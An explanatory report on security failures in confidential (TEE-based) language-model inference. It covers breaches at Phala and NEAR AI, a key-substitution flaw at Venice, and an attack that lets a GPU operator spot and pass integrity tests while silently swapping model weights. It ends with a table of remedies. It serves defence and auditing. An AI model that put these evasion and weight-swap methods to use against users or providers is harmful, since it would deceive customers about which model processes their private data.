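A test for data leaks exposed the case of Phala, whose receipts appeared earlier. Over several months, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt contained fake Amazon cloud credentials, so any attempt to log in with them revealed which prompt someone had read. On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, without naming them.

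Phala was apparently one of the three. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) reports that OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and sent nothing after 11 November. Phala runs models only in TEEs, but the breached server was in a developer bypass mode. Citing Phala's incident report, Miller says the intruder also had to break into the company's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems with production traffic passing through software in bypass mode.

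The known harm was to customers' privacy. But if a server can skip the checks on what it runs, its operator or an intruder could also load a different model. A customer's program that required valid evidence from that server should have refused to connect. Customers who reached Phala through a router probably left that check to the router.

Phala had also suffered a break-in on 31 May and 1 June. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in a control API that let an attacker add a start-up script to customers' confidential virtual machines, where it may have read decrypted secrets. A customer reported something odd more than 16 hours after the first confirmed change, and Phala acknowledges that its own monitoring had not detected the attack. A start-up script could also tamper with model files, and an attestation quote would reveal the script only if the measurements covered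 it.

At NEAR AI, another company that sells inference in TEEs, an intruder got inside the protected environment. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), dated 9 November, says the intruder exploited a flaw in the serving program SGLang to run code on one inference server, and reached other systems from there. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents that were running outside the TEE. Two customers' API keys also appeared in exposed logs. On 8 November, the intruder could have seen requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. The company says confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

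Miller traces the flaw to SGLang's weight-update route, which could execute incoming data as code. SGLang relies on the operator to protect this route with an administrator password, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let outside requests through.

NEAR AI does not report any change to the model. But the route exists to replace weights, so someone who could reach it might have replaced them. The quotes would have remained valid, and a weight hash computed at start-up would have been out of date. A verified disk like Tinfoil's would not have helped either, because new weights can arrive over the network. That same week, an intruder replaced a model at Prime Intellect.

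A dishonest provider could leave such a route open on purpose. It could start the server with the advertised model, load a cheaper one later and, if anyone noticed, blame a forgotten password.

### What the volunteer auditors caught and missed

NEAR AI publishes the code and configuration of its confidential service, so anyone could see that the password was missing. A customer who compared the measurement with the published configuration would have confirmed only that the server was running that configuration, including the open route.

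Volunteers came close to catching the problem. teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July, dozens in all. In August, it noted that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September, that only the proxy kept outsiders from reaching them. But the reviewers did not realise that one of the routes could run code, and they missed the flaw in the proxy.

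Automated checks were also inconclusive. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public scoreboard, re-verifies providers' attestation evidence every day and adds a manual assessment. It rated NEAR AI "Stage 1", partly because the company records configuration changes on a public blockchain. Phala's models got the lower "Stage 0" because they failed the test for backdoors and debugging paths. The concern about Phala was justified, but NEAR AI's better record-keeping did not make its configuration safe.

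Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed a flaw in the encryption offered by Venice, a company that resells attested inference. The customer's program sends a public key for encrypting the answer, but it sends the key in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time. An insider could substitute another key and read the answers. The insider could probably also replace an answer with one from a cheaper model, unless the customer checked a signed receipt. The first review dated from March, and the researcher KTibow found the flaw in November.

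Miller explains that auditors look for places where the host could change what runs, or what the software can reach, without changing the attestation. This takes time and skill, and few people get paid to do it. Miller reports that the only professional audit of this software was a 2025 audit of dstack, a component shared by NEAR AI's and Phala's systems. None of the providers he knows of has a bug bounty that covers the software.

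*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that the security company Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's private AI service before launch, and that Meta then patched. Trail of Bits concludes that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability".

### Models that are only partly inside the TEE

Some systems keep only part of the work in a TEE, because older TEEs are too small or slow for a whole language model. An unprotected GPU does the large matrix multiplications, and the TEE checks the results. If the provider controls that GPU, only this check prevents the provider from using weights that are cheaper to run.

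Two such systems, Soter and TSQP, hide test inputs among the real data. At the start, the TEE stores ten inputs m₁ to m₁₀ and the correct results F(m₁) to F(m₁₀), where F is one of the model's linear operations. For each test, it chooses random coefficients αᵢ and computes

m′ = Σ αᵢmᵢ and F(m′) = Σ αᵢF(mᵢ).

The GPU receives m′ mixed in with real activations. If it returns the wrong result for m′, the TEE stops the session.

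*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls the GPU can recognise these tests. Every test input is a combination of the same ten vectors, so they all lie in one ten-dimensional space. A real activation, which may contain thousands of numbers, almost never does. After seeing enough batches, the attacker can identify the space, then compute the tests correctly and tamper with everything else. The attack completely bypassed the integrity checks. A related attack, on a scheme that hides a model's weights, recovered the secrets of one Llama 3 8B layer in about six minutes.

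Saini and colleagues considered companies that install private models on customers' devices, so their attacker is the person who holds the device. A provider has the same control over its GPU as that person has over the device. It could use the advertised weights for the tests and an 8-bit copy for the real activations.

Using new random tests each time would prevent this, but the TEE would have to compute the correct answers itself. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that takes about 17 million multiplications per test, compared with about 82,000 to combine the ten stored inputs and results. With that much computation, it makes more sense to run the whole model in protected memory, which Nvidia's H100 and later GPUs allow.

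### Remedies

| Failure | Remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Server in bypass mode | Measure the setting, and refuse servers that use it | Customers who never check |
| Open route for new weights | Leave the route out of the measured software | Other bugs that let an intruder run code |
| Unsafe configuration discovered later | Permanent public log of what ran | The log cannot prevent the harm |
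| Stolen attestation key | Revocation by the manufacturer | Thefts that nobody has noticed |
| Provider with physical access | Hardware held by a third party | The third party may be dishonest or careless |
| Predictable tests of an unprotected GPU | Whole model inside the TEE | Attacks on the TEE itself |

NEAR AI has deployed a fix for the SGLang flaw on all its servers. A password on the weight-update route would also have kept the intruder out, but it would not stop a dishonest provider, which would know it. To rule out a downgrade, the measured software must either lack the route or block every request to it, including the provider's own.

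A public log is most useful to customers who have saved their receipts. If reviewers later discover a dangerous setting, the log shows which days servers ran with it, and those customers can work out which answers to distrust.

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only if it learns of the theft, and a provider that extracts a key from its own processor has no reason to report it. Revocation also works only if customers' software checks for revoked keys. A February 2026 post on LunarCrush, a site that collects social media posts, claims that dstack's verification accepted machines whose keys Intel had revoked. A single post is weak evidence, but any customer can test their own software for this fault.

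Keeping the hardware away from the provider deals with the physical attacks more directly. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing checks on a processor's location, or lists of approved processors in secure buildings. Intel suggests that machine owners identify the certificates of the processors they control. A customer's program could then accept quotes only from processors that a known data centre company vouches for. If the provider only rents a virtual machine there, it doesn't control the host software either, so it would need the data centre's help to use attacks like Mior or SKYFALL.

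The most general remedy is a second check that doesn't depend on the same hardware. A zero-knowledge proof is one such check, but for now it works only for short requests. For longer ones, an auditor can rerun a random sample on hardware the provider has never handled, if the customer is willing to share those prompts. A run-time monitor like EVOLVE's doesn't qualify, because the same attestation key signs its results, so anyone who stole the key could forge them too.
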